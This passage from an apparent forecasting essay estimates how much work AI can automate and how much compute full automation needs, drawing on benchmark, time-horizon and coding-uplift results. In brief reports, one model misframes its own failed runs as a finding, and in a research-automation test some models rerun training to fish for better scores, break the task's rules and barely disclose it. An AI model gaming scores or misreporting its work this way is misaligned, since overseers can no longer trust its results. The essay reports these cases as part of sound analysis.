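Here w is the share of the AI's work that the expert accepts. On average, a GDPval task took an expert 404 minutes and a review took 109. With GPT-5's win rate of 39 percent, trying the AI first was only 1.12 times as fast as having the expert do everything. If ties count as acceptable, w is 84.9 percent, and the expert spends 109 minutes on review and an average of 61 on redoing failed work. This saves 58 percent of the expert's time, well short of 85 percent. The calculation somewhat understates the time AI saves, because it leaves out the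 reviews that employers often give human work too.

Errors also compound when tasks depend on each other. If a job consists of ten tasks and AI has an independent 84.9 percent chance of doing each one acceptably, it will do all ten acceptably only 19 percent of the time (0.849^10). An employer could save a lot of labour but would still need someone to find and fix the mistakes.

Work that loses a GDPval comparison can still be useful. When experts looked again at the tasks GPT-5 had lost, they most often judged its work acceptable but weaker than the professional's. They rated about 29 percent of the losses as bad or catastrophic, including about 3 percent as catastrophic, a category that includes giving a wrong diagnosis or insulting a customer. If the same proportions hold for GPT-5.5, about one task in 200 would end in a catastrophic mistake. That rate may be tolerable in drafting advertisements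 but not in medicine.

Davidson's test also requires AI to be profitable. On GDPval, running GPT-5 cost less than a dollar per task, compared with $361 for the expert's time and $86 for the review. On RLI, if Fable 5 spent its whole $150 budget on every project and succeeded on 15.8 percent, each acceptable result would cost about $950 before checking, compared with the freelancers' average price of $633. Using Fable 5 for every project would then lose money, though it could be profitable for a client who knew in advance which projects it could do. Running costs fall so quickly that price alone should not prevent clients from using AI for such projects for long.

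### Why use lags behind ability

Research by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis found less adoption of AI at work than the industry's publicity implies, as Potts reported in *A New Report Reveals Why Robots Aren’t Taking Your Job Anytime Soon* (2026). But we can't tell from adoption whether AI has reached 20 percent, because Davidson's test counts work that organisations could hand over, even if they haven't. An employee who asks a chatbot a question every few months may also count as a user, even though AI may have taken over none of their work.

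Organisations can be slow to use technology that already works. Patwardhan and colleagues note that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy, because regulations, habits and procedures had to change first. Davidson's test allows only one year for such changes. GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026 and Fable 5 in June, so even a company that started at once might not finish until the middle of 2027.

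Gradual improvement may also have little visible effect until AI meets the full standard for a task. Hong and colleagues argue that when work meets 65 percent of the requirements, a person still has to find and correct the faults. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 percent of its runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. By contrast, Fable 5.1 usually makes an acceptable basic chart on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step and has removed the task from the test, so a result of "no task fully met" leaves out work that AI had already learned to do.

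In other cases, AI remains unused because it costs too much. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues write in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026) that many tasks are not worth the price of Fable 5.2. The gap between what can be automated and what can be automated profitably is widest in physical work. According to Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026), robots can perform three-quarters of physical tasks in the US, mostly in limited settings, but are cost-competitive for only 0.3 percent of all job tasks. Under Davidson's definition, that three-quarters of physical tasks would not count as readily automatable.

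### From a test score to a share of wages

We can estimate how much work AI could do from GDPval's score of 84.9 percent, assuming that total US wages are about $10 trillion a year. For a generous estimate, we treat every win or tie as work that AI could take over, and apply the score to all the pay in the 44 occupations. For a strict estimate, we count only the 60 percent of work that must be digital for an occupation to qualify, treat a GDPval win as a good draft, and use RLI's success rate for work that AI could deliver on its own.

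| | Generous reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|
| Pay in the 44 occupations | $3 trillion | $3 trillion |
| Digital share of the work | 100% | 60% |
| Share of digital work that AI could take over | 84.9% | 15.8% |
| Pay for that work | $2.5 trillion | $0.28 trillion |
| Share of all US wages | 25% | 3% |

The results differ ninefold, mainly because of the success rates. Both readings also assume that AI can do nothing outside the 44 occupations, which Anthropic's figures can roughly correct. Anthropic found that three-quarters of physical tasks make up 34 percent of working hours, so all physical tasks would make up about 45 percent and non-physical work about 55 percent. Applying the two success rates to all non-physical work gives 47 percent of all work on the generous reading and 9 percent on the strict one. To reach 20 percent of all work, AI would have to take over about 36 percent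 of non-physical work, a little more than twice RLI's current success rate.

The strict reading is probably too low, because RLI contains an unusual amount of work that AI does badly and its agents are not tailored to a particular employer, although Davidson's definition allows this. But the generous reading has more serious problems, because it leaves out the time spent on review, the missing context and the parts of each job that GDPval does not cover. The true share is probably between the two and below 20 percent. The case that AI has already passed 20 percent depends on the assumption that nobody needs to check work that experts rate highly.

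Even automating 3 percent of cognitive tasks would put AI well ahead of Davidson's original forecast, in which AI reaches 1 percent only around 2029 under his model's default settings.

### What each reading implies for the compute needed

Suppose the compute gap between automating 20 percent of cognitive tasks and automating all of them is still 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs). On Davidson's curve, each doubling of AI's share below 20 percent takes about 0.46 OOMs. If AI's share is now 3 percent, it needs 1.3 OOMs more compute to reach 20 percent and 5.3 to reach full automation. If the share is 10 percent, full automation is about 4.5 OOMs away. On the generous reading, the share is 25 percent, which is already past the 20 percent mark. About 3.7 OOMs then remain, assuming the last 80 percent of tasks are spread evenly over the 4 OOMs.

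If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, 5.3 OOMs take 4.9 years and 3.7 OOMs take 3.5 years. A ninefold difference in estimates of how much cognitive work AI can do today therefore changes the estimated date of full automation by only about a year and a half, provided that the gap is 4 OOMs.

But if AI has already passed the 20 percent mark, the gap between that mark and full automation may be wider than Davidson estimated. The rerun of his model put the best systems of late 2024 at about 10^27 effective FLOP, measured against 2022 algorithms. Two more years of growth at 12-fold a year bring that to about 10^29. Measured against Davidson's base year of 2020, the figure is roughly 10^30 if algorithms also became three times as efficient each year between 2020 and 2022. If AI reached the 20 percent mark at 10^30 instead of Davidson's 10^32, and full automation still requires 10^36, the gap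 is 6 OOMs instead of 4, and almost all of that increase in compute is still to come. The gap stays at 4 OOMs only if full automation also takes 100 times less compute than Davidson thought. Test scores can't settle which is true, because they don't measure how much more compute AI would need to do the work it still fails at.

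## Work that is easy to check and work that is not

If new methods helped mainly with the easier tasks, AI could reach the 20 percent mark early while full automation stayed as far away as before. Something like this has been happening since 2024. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the results, as it often can in software and mathematics. AI can now do months' worth of human work on large software projects whose results can be checked this way, but it still does poorly at research that calls for judgement. On Davidson's figures, a method equivalent to 2 orders of magnitude (OOMs) more compute on easily checked tasks, but no help on the rest, would widen the compute gap between the 20 percent mark and full automation from 4 OOMs to 6 without making full automation any more distant.

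### Software projects that take people months

Ryan Greenblatt's April 2026 post for Redwood Research, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, covers software engineering (SWE) tasks that are easy to check and need few ideas that are not already on the internet. Writing a replacement for an existing program is a typical case, because the agent can compare how the two programs behave. Greenblatt gave agents two projects that would take people 3 to 30 person-years, with guidance that took an hour or two to write. The agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them. One result came close to a large closed-source program or beat it in some respects, but it had bugs, missing features and low-quality code.

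Greenblatt estimated that in March 2026 the 50 percent time horizon on such tasks was between a month and several years, about 20 times as long as on METR's own tasks. Greenblatt had expected a ratio of about 4. Cotra reported that METR's standard horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, and 20 times that is 240 hours, or a month and a half of work.

METR's recent trend suggests that tasks get about 5.3 times longer per OOM of effective compute. At that rate:

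value of a 20-fold longer horizon = log 20 ÷ log 5.3 ≈ 1.8 OOMs

Greenblatt had expected a fourfold ratio, which would be worth 0.8 OOMs, about 1 OOM less than the 20-fold ratio. With the other conversion rates derived from METR's data, the 20-fold ratio is worth between 1.4 and 3.4 OOMs. Programs can score most of METR's tasks too, so the advantage of work that is easy to check over work that is hard to check is probably larger.

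Partly because of these results, Greenblatt raised the estimated probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15 percent to just under 30. Other reasons included an expected increase in training compute during 2026. A footnote gives a probability of perhaps 26 percent if full automation means that losing every human researcher would slow progress by only about 5 percent.

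The update did not assume that most AI research is easy to check. Experiments at AI companies are often expensive, and choosing and interpreting them takes judgement. Writing fast code for a precisely specified experiment counts as easily checked work, but speeding up a full-scale training run mostly doesn't, because testing each change is expensive.

### Why a cheap check helps so much

Automatic checks help during training because reinforcement learning has to grade a huge number of attempts, and a program can grade each one with almost no compute. They also help when the agent is at work. The agent writes tests, runs its program against them, fixes whatever fails, and repeats this until its compute budget runs out. A bad decision along the way then does little harm, because a later test is likely to expose it.

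The simple model of a task as a series of independent steps shows how much self-checking could be worth. An agent that makes an error at a fraction ε of steps has a horizon of about 0.69 ÷ ε steps. If it finds and repairs a share c of its errors, the horizon becomes

n ≈ 0.69 ÷ (ε × (1 − c))

An agent that repairs 95 percent of its errors has a horizon 20 times as long as one that repairs none. Self-checking could therefore explain Greenblatt's whole ratio, although nobody has measured what share of their errors agents repair.

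Greenblatt's impressions also suggest that an agent's ability to check its own work matters more than a developer's ability to score that work during training. AI seems to do much worse on tasks that a developer can score but the agent cannot easily check than on tasks the agent can check. It seems to do only somewhat worse still on tasks that are hard for anyone to score.

Another explanation, from a commenter on the post, is that these projects are unusually easy to split up. Someone who knows little about the project can pick one failing test, look at the original program to see what should happen, and fix the problem. A large team could therefore finish the project even if each member stayed only a few days. The commenter proposed measuring the horizon by how long each member would have to stay, and thought this might be only a few days or a week. Such a team would probably also write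 low-quality code with many mistakes in the parts the tests did not cover, as the agents did.

Greenblatt largely agreed, but pointed out that the agents had not needed an unlimited budget, since they cost between 1 and 100 percent of what people would have charged. An AI with a one-week horizon by the commenter's measure could also be very useful, because a company can run many copies of it.

The commenter's explanation affects forecasts. If the long horizons come mainly from reinforcement learning, more of the same training should extend them to other work. If they come mainly from how the projects are structured, progress will be slower on work that requires one person to understand the whole problem.

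### Results on work that is harder to check

In August 2025, METR compared automatic and human checks of code written by an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent attempted 18 tasks from two open-source projects, and its code passed the maintainers' tests 38 percent of the time. METR reviewed 15 of the results by hand and found none that the projects could have accepted without changes. Code that passed the tests still took about 26 minutes to fix, for tasks that had taken the maintainers 1.3 hours on average. Inadequate tests and documentation were among the most common faults.

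That model is long out of date, and agents have since progressed from tasks of about an hour to projects of months. They have improved less at work that calls for judgement. Newsroom America reported that in METR's November 2026 tests, models failed to design useful evaluations and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on research that cannot be checked automatically. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from what a model was built for. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI models, and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers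 who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

The agents handled nearly all the engineering, including literature searches, repairs to crashed machines and hundreds of experiments. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors. But the reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had begun with ideas much like the human authors', then abandoned them after experiments too small to be conclusive. One agent planned to explore for 42 hours but chose its approach after 5. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats and kept the same approach. Both agents finished with more than half of their budget for AI models unspent, so a larger budget would probably not have helped.

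When Kirgis and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol one of the questions, it failed in nearly all the same ways. But two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the work. It is also unclear how much progress at AI companies depends on open-ended research like this, since much of that progress may come from steadily improving a measured score.

AI can fall short of people even on work with a measured score. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked two models to invent a training method that would beat a strong baseline, and gave each 3,000 hours of GPU time. They compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. At equal training time, and excluding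 gains from breaking the task's rules, it achieved 15 percent. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models had repeated almost identical training runs to get a better score by chance. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. The newer GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 could not match the human method even though it was in their training data, so coming up with the idea was only part of the difficulty.

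AI can do some tasks that need new ideas. For example, it has settled long-open mathematical problems such as VP ≠ VNP. A proof checker can verify a formal proof exactly and with little compute, whereas a training experiment takes many hours of GPU time and its result depends partly on luck. In the table, AI's success is more closely related to how reliable the check is and how much compute it takes than to how much the task needs new ideas.

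| Work | Available check | New ideas needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing existing software (Greenblatt) | Cheap and fairly reliable | Few | Months of useful work |
| Proving theorems | Cheap and exact for formal proofs | Often many | Long-open problems solved |
| Inventing a training method (Owen and Bye) | Expensive and noisy | Some | 15 percent of the human gain at best |
| Answering an open research question (Kirgis and colleagues) | Expert opinion | Some | Both papers rejected |

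Checks also matter because AI is unreliable on long tasks. Greenblatt expected that by the end of 2026, AI would succeed about half the time on easily checked software tasks that take people years or decades. It would probably reach a 90 percent success rate only on those that take people hours or days.

An employer can quickly identify failed results if there is a cheap test for them. Otherwise, the employer has to review all of the work to find the faults, which reduces the savings that Davidson's standard of profitable automation requires.

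### How a one-sided gain widens the gap

Davidson's central figures put the 20 percent mark at 10^32 effective FLOP and full automation at 10^36. Suppose a new method reduces the compute needed for easily checked tasks 100-fold, or 2 OOMs, and makes no difference to other tasks. Suppose also that the first fifth of tasks AI learns to do are all easy to check, while the last ones are not. The 20 percent mark falls to 10^30 and full automation stays at 10^36:

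compute gap before the method = 36 − 32 = 4 OOMs

compute gap after the method = 36 − 30 = 6 OOMs

The table compares this with other possible effects, for a hypothetical best system at 10^29 effective FLOP and growth of 12-fold a year.

| Effect of the new method | 20 percent mark | Full automation | Compute gap (OOMs) | Years to 20 percent | Years to full automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^32 | 10^36 | 4 | 2.8 | 6.5 |
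| 2 OOMs on easily checked tasks only | 10^30 | 10^36 | 6 | 0.9 | 6.5 |
| 2 OOMs on easily checked tasks, 1 on the rest | 10^30 | 10^35 | 5 | 0.9 | 5.6 |
| 2 OOMs on all tasks | 10^30 | 10^34 | 4 | 0.9 | 4.6 |

If the method helps only with easily checked tasks, AI has large economic effects almost two years sooner, but the date of full automation does not change. The gap between the two grows from 3.7 years to 5.6. These figures leave out AI's own contribution to research. In Davidson's full model, AI that reached 20 percent earlier would start speeding up research earlier, which would bring full automation forward somewhat.

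The gap widens this much only if easily checked tasks make up at least a fifth of paid work. Suppose they make up a tenth, and AI would have been able to do all of them by 10^32 anyway. The method lets AI do that tenth with less compute, but AI still needs 10^32 to do enough other work to reach 20 percent, so the gap stays at 4 OOMs. Programming and mathematics account for far less than a fifth of all pay, so a gain limited to easily checked tasks will widen Davidson's gap substantially only if a lot of other office work can also be checked easily. Such a gain could move the 1 percent mark much more easily.

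A one-sided gain can also mislead forecasters, because the formula for effective compute has only one figure for algorithmic efficiency. Researchers usually estimate that figure from tests with known answers, as Epoch AI did for reasoning methods. In the example, they would measure a 100-fold gain and move the best system from 10^29 to 10^31 effective FLOP. The 20 percent mark would stay at 10^32, but full automation would have to move up to 10^38 because the method did not help with the hardest tasks, so the gap between the two would again be 6 OOMs. A forecaster who moved the best system to 10^31 but left full automation at 10^36 would expect full automation 1.9 years too early.

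### Whether hard-to-check work will catch up

One reason to expect AI to catch up is that pass-or-fail grading can hide steady progress. A researcher asked 12 models spanning three years to reproduce the same AI safety experiment, and counted how many of 14 requirements each attempt met. Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed overall, but the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5. GPT-5.6 succeeded in all three of its attempts. In 2023 the attempts were so poor that a grader could hardly have told better ones from worse, so the task would have seemed unsuitable for reinforcement learning. Open-ended research may look unsuitable now for the same reason. But this experiment was largely a coding task with a published answer, so it is weak evidence about judgement.

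Better graders could let developers train AI on work that is hard to check. If AI can judge research better than it can do research, developers can use its judgements as rewards. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds of revision, and it found many of the faults that the human experts found. But both of the agents' papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have made the same decisions. The AI reviews also listed the most serious faults among many minor ones, and the agents treated them all about equally.

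Training against an imperfect grader also risks teaching a model to exploit the grader's mistakes, much as the models in Owen and Bye's test exploited chance. If Greenblatt is right that self-checking matters more than training, a grader will help most if it uses little enough compute for agents to consult it while they work. The agents in the NeurIPS experiment could already consult a grader this way, but they used its advice poorly.

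AI could also help people find better methods for hard-to-check work before it can do such work alone. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which people had eight hours of active work to make a training script run faster. They were randomly assigned either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. According to Mowshowitz, METR also saw no bottleneck that would stop AI-assisted progress at Anthropic from accelerating further.

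OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still decide which ideas and results to pursue.

Faster work on well-defined tasks may not produce many more discoveries. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) found that people and AI were discovering software vulnerabilities much faster than before and mathematical results somewhat faster. The rate for optimisations had not risen dramatically, even though it is usually easy to measure whether one works. The figures cover only public discoveries and predate the AI-written proofs of November. Another commenter on Greenblatt's post suggested that AI mainly speeds up discoveries that people would have made within about two years with the same computing power,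 and does little for those that would have taken 15 years.

Larger training runs may also fail to give AI the ability to learn from experience. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a benchmark, based on a complex board game, that tests whether models get better at a difficult task by attempting it. The results suggested that they struggle to do this. Researchers develop much of their judgement from experience, and it can take them years to find out whether an idea was any good. Developers cannot easily reproduce such slow feedback in training. If no amount of scaling can supply the ability to learn from experience, the compute gap has no definite value.

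None of these results establishes a permanent barrier. Some of the agents' failures look fixable with ordinary training, especially their poor sense of time and budget. Greenblatt noticed that Opus 4.5 used too few resources and Opus 4.6 too many, which suggests that developers can at least change this behaviour quickly. Judgement has improved more slowly. Greenblatt thinks that outside the fields where developers use a lot of reinforcement learning, judgement depends mostly on pretraining, and that pretraining has progressed perhaps 2 to 3 times more slowly than AI as a whole. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year but judgement benefits from only a third to a half of those OOMs, an improvement in judgement that needs 4 OOMs would take 7 to 11 years instead of 3.7.

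So I would expect hard-to-check work to follow, but with a delay that leaves the compute gap wider than 4 OOMs for some time.

The delay could be shorter if judgement depends on pretraining, because OpenAI's pretraining has improved much faster since February 2026. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their experiment on more papers with newer models, including Fable 5 and Opus 5.

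## The AI Futures Model: estimating the compute needed to automate coding

Much coding is easy to check, which favours AI, and automating it would speed up AI research. The AI Futures Model estimates how much effective compute AI needs before it can do all the coding at a leading AI company. A simple version of its August 2026 forecast implies that AI needs about 2 to 2.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) more effective compute than that month's systems had. This gap depends on how much AI already speeds up people's work, and estimates of that speedup range from 4 percent to 12-fold. The model gives a much rougher account of how automated coding would lead to AI that can do nearly all cognitive work.

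### A requirement based on trends

Davidson's model and GATE both base their compute requirement for full automation on Cotra's comparisons with the human brain. AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, dropped those comparisons in its *AI Futures Model* (2025) because it thought benchmark trends had become better evidence. It conceded that brain comparisons had a good record. For example, Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, has since 2001 given human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2028.

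The model's first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI for which a leading AI company would sooner lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. More exactly, the AI must be as productive on its own as the company's programmers would be without AI, while using no more than 5 percent of the company's compute. The model simulates progress towards this point in a loop:

1. Project the leading company's computing power and staff forward.
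2. Add up the coding that people and AI agents can do at the current level of capability.
3. Combine this with compute for experiments and with "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, to get the amount of research done.
4. Convert the research into more efficient algorithms, with each further gain harder to find.
5. Update effective compute, which sets AI's capability the next time round.

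The second step needs a curve for the share of coding tasks that AI can do. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, use a logistic curve, which one can write as

share automated = A ÷ (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

where x is the logarithm of effective compute, m the midpoint, k the steepness and A the level at which the curve flattens out. If A were exactly 1, the share would approach 100 percent without ever reaching it, and people would always remain better at some coding tasks. The forecasters found that unrealistic and set A above 1. Full automation then happens at a definite amount of compute, x = m + ln(1 ÷ (A − 1)) ÷ k.

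The estimate depends heavily on the choice of A, but AI's current performance provides almost no evidence about A. With an invented steepness of 2, full automation of coding lies 2.2 OOMs above the 20 percent mark if A is 1.05 and 3.0 OOMs above it if A is 1.01, yet the two curves are nearly identical at 20 percent. Forecasters therefore need other evidence of where full automation lies, and the main change to the model in 2026 was in the evidence they used.

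### A capability index in place of effective compute

In August the model's website began to show scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by default. One reason is that effective compute already depends on some measure of capability, because a claim that new algorithms save compute means that they reach an equal level of ability with less. Lifland and colleagues also had growing doubts that a single compute figure determines what AI can do. They assume a straight-line relation between the index and the logarithm of effective compute E:

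ECI = 161 + 15 × (log E − log E(August 2026)) ÷ g

Here 161 is the August score, 15 is the points gained per year, and g is the OOMs gained per year. Each OOM is worth 13.9 points if effective compute grows 12-fold a year (g = 1.08), and 10.9 points if it grows 24-fold. The second figure agrees better with the earlier comparison of GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, which gave 8.5 to 11.4 points per OOM on Anthropic's version of the index.

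The index is easier to observe than effective compute, but a high score does not mean a model can do paid work, as Epoch AI found with its own staff's tasks.

### Forecasts based on time horizons

The first version of the model set the requirement from METR's time horizons. The forecasters extended the relation between horizon and effective compute, then guessed how long a horizon an Automated Coder would need. The results came out 3 to 5 years later than those of the team's *AI 2027* model. With median settings, the older model had put a "superhuman coder", a slightly more demanding milestone, in January 2027, and the new one put it in December 2031. AI Futures Project divided the five years roughly as follows:

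| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it can do all the coding | 2 years |
| Computing power and staff grow more slowly | 1 year |
| Experiments need compute as well as labour | 1 year |
| New estimates of other inputs, mostly about time horizons | 1 year |

Only about 0.6 years of this came directly from disappointing data, which showed slower growth in horizons at 80 percent success. Most of the rest came from corrections to the model. Because ideas get harder to find, permanently doubling research output speeds up algorithmic progress by an amount that fades over time. The older version had assumed that algorithms would keep improving twice as fast. It also overestimated how much partly capable AI speeds up research, in part because of a programming error.

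The result depended heavily on the shape of the horizon trend. Kokotajlo's settings gave an Automated Coder in 2029 if horizons grew faster than exponentially, and in 2034 if they grew exponentially at the same initial pace. An exponential trend with the faster doubling time seen since 2024 gave a date of 2030.

By the spring, coding agents had improved faster than the team expected. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added METR's new task set and results for three new models. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the horizons' doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo also lowered the 80 percent success horizon he required of an Automated Coder from three years of work to one.

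Faster horizon doubling and a shorter required horizon can both reduce the compute required. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, a doubling every 5.5 months takes 0.49 OOMs and a doubling every 4 months takes 0.36, so ten doublings take 3.6 OOMs instead of about 5. Cutting the required horizon from three years to one removes 1.6 doublings, or another 0.6 OOMs. The first reduction disappears if horizons grew faster only because effective compute grew faster.

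| Forecast | Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder | Lifland's median | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | Research automation modelled differently |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | Coding uplift and revenue added |

Halstead, who joined the forecast in August, gave a median of January 2029. Lifland's 10th-to-90th-percentile range was wide, from June 2027 to October 2070. The August forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, which the team had not made clear before.

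### Revenue and coding uplift

The August update kept time horizons as one way of setting the requirement and added two others. One of the new methods uses the revenue of the leading AI company, which had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI. The forecasters extended that trend and guessed what revenue a company would have when it first built an Automated Coder. If the ECI rose 15 points a year, revenue would grow tenfold annually, but they expected growth to slow to 5- to 7-fold. Revenue is an indirect measure of coding ability because it also depends on profit margins and on how much compute a company reserves for customers.

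The team preferred coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the simple version of the method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put the August uplift at 2, its doubling time at 5 months and the level for an Automated Coder at 20:

doublings needed = log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) ≈ 4.2

time needed = 4.2 × 5 ≈ 21 months

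This gives a date of May 2028. At 15 points a year, 21 months adds about 27 points to the ECI, bringing it to 188. The additional compute needed is 1.9 OOMs at 12-fold annual growth and 2.4 OOMs at 24-fold.

An error in the final uplift matters little here. It is 32 in the full model's median case, but Kokotajlo chose 20 because an Automated Coder could do the work less efficiently than people. Using 32 adds only three and a half months and 0.3 to 0.4 OOMs. By contrast, nobody knows whether an Automated Coder needs a horizon of a month, a century or infinite length.

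In the full model, uplift grows faster than exponentially as AI approaches full automation. The forecasters enter the current uplift and its growth rate, which determine where the S-shaped curve reaches 100 percent.

All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, although he had chosen the inputs before seeing the results. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but one person chose all the inputs, and all three methods extend trends from the same few years of rapid progress, so a slowdown in AI progress would make them all wrong. Kokotajlo also considered how closely events had followed *AI 2027*. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and later raised the estimate to 75 percent. At that pace, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

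In November, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record ECI score of 174, 13 points above the August reading of 161. At 15 points a year, that is more than ten months of progress in three. The comparison is fair only if both scores use the same scale and describe the best model of the time. In September, Epoch AI estimated growth at 14 points a year, so the size of a point has probably not changed, although the whole scale could have shifted. But 161 looks low for August. On Anthropic's version of the index, o1 scores 142.5, and growth of 14 points a year from o1's release in December 2024 would give about 166 by August. From 166, the rise to November was 8 points, still more than twice what the trend implied.

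If the August score of 161 was right, an Automated Coder needs about 14 points more than Fable 5.2, or 1.0 to 1.2 OOMs. If the true score was 166, it needs about 19 points more, or 1.3 to 1.7 OOMs.

### How much AI speeds up programmers

The calculation is more sensitive to the present uplift than to the final one. In the following table, only the present uplift varies, and the doubling time stays at 5 months.

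| Uplift in August 2026 | Basis | Months to 20x | ECI points | OOMs at 12-fold growth | OOMs at 24-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | METR's trial, new participants | 44 | 56 | 4.0 | 5.1 |
| 1.2x | METR's trial, returning participants | 33 | 41 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| 1.75x | Greenblatt's estimate for research engineering | 23 | 29 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| 2x | Kokotajlo's median | 21 | 27 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
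| 4x | Survey of Anthropic's staff | 13 | 17 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

The lowest figures come from the only randomised experiment. METR (2026) asked 57 experienced open-source developers to list tasks from their own projects, more than 800 in all, and decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. Ten of the developers had taken part in an earlier trial, in which AI tools from early 2025 made tasks take 19 percent longer. This time AI shortened their tasks by 18 percent, an uplift of 1 ÷ 0.82, or about 1.2. For the 47 newcomers, it shortened tasks by 4 percent. The confidence intervals for both groups include zero.

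METR considers these results too low. Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers said they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Other developers declined to take part, perhaps partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Some developers ran several agents at once or did other work while an agent was busy, so their recorded times are unreliable.

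The trial is also older than the forecast that uses it. It began in August 2025, and METR reported the results in February 2026. If uplift minus one doubled every 5 months, an uplift of 1.2 in late 2025 would have grown to about 1.7 by August 2026. An uplift of 1.04 would have grown to only 1.14, but the sample behind that estimate is the one most likely to have left out keen users of AI.

Anthropic's April 2026 survey gave a much higher average of 4x for its unreleased model Mythos Preview. Greenblatt doubted this figure in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, partly because Anthropic had not explained what it asked. A "4x uplift" could mean that AI helps as much as making every employee four times faster at everything, including meetings and thinking. It could also mean that AI helps as much as hiring three extra people for every employee,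 which is worth less because people working in parallel get in one another's way. Or it could mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI, which is weaker still because people with AI take on low-value tasks they would otherwise have skipped. METR (2026) tried to separate these effects in a May survey by asking about the value of people's work as well as its speed.

Greenblatt guessed that uplift, in the first and most demanding sense, was 1.55x for all research staff and 1.75x for research engineering. If the uplift had really been 4x, Greenblatt's median estimate of the time until an Automated Coder would have fallen from about four years to 1.3. Almost all of that change would have come from learning that AI was already closer to the milestone, and so that the remaining compute gap was smaller, with little from expecting faster progress.

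Output figures also suggest that METR's trial missed much of the effect. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculated that, under several standard economic models, this increase would mean that coding agents alone had made researchers more than twice as productive. The calculation assumes that each line is as useful and concise as before, but agents may well write longer code. Not all of Kwa's colleagues at METR agreed with the conclusion.

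A starting uplift between 1.7 and 2 therefore seems reasonable for August, which would put full automation of coding about 2 to 3 OOMs away. The estimated doubling time of uplift minus one has weaker support. Reported uplift at Anthropic rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so this quantity grew 12-fold, doubling about every two months. Mythos Preview was ahead of the company's long-run trend, and correcting for this lengthens the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo settled on 5 months, deferring partly to Lifland and Greenblatt.

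Lifland and colleagues argue that exaggeration by staff affects the doubling time only if the exaggeration has grown. This is true if staff overstate the extra speed by a constant factor, but not if they report 1.25x when AI gives them no help, because the true extra speed then started near zero and has no meaningful doubling time. This is a realistic worry because participants in METR's first trial thought AI was helping them when it slowed them down. METR (2026) also criticised a survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

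### From coding to other cognitive work

Programmers earn far less than a fifth of all pay, so an Automated Coder would not by itself bring AI to Davidson's 20 percent mark. It affects the rest of the forecast by speeding up AI research, and the model tracks that effect through two further stages.

In the next stage, AI matches the research taste of the company's best researcher. The team calls this system, which makes all human AI researchers unnecessary, a Superhuman AI Researcher. How soon it follows the Automated Coder depends on how good AI's taste already is, how quickly taste improves with effective compute, and how much a shortage of compute for experiments slows research. In August, Lifland estimated that an experiment chosen by a top researcher is worth four times as much as one chosen by a median researcher. The team had little direct data on AI's taste, so it estimated the rate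 of improvement from how quickly AI had passed through the human range on other measures.

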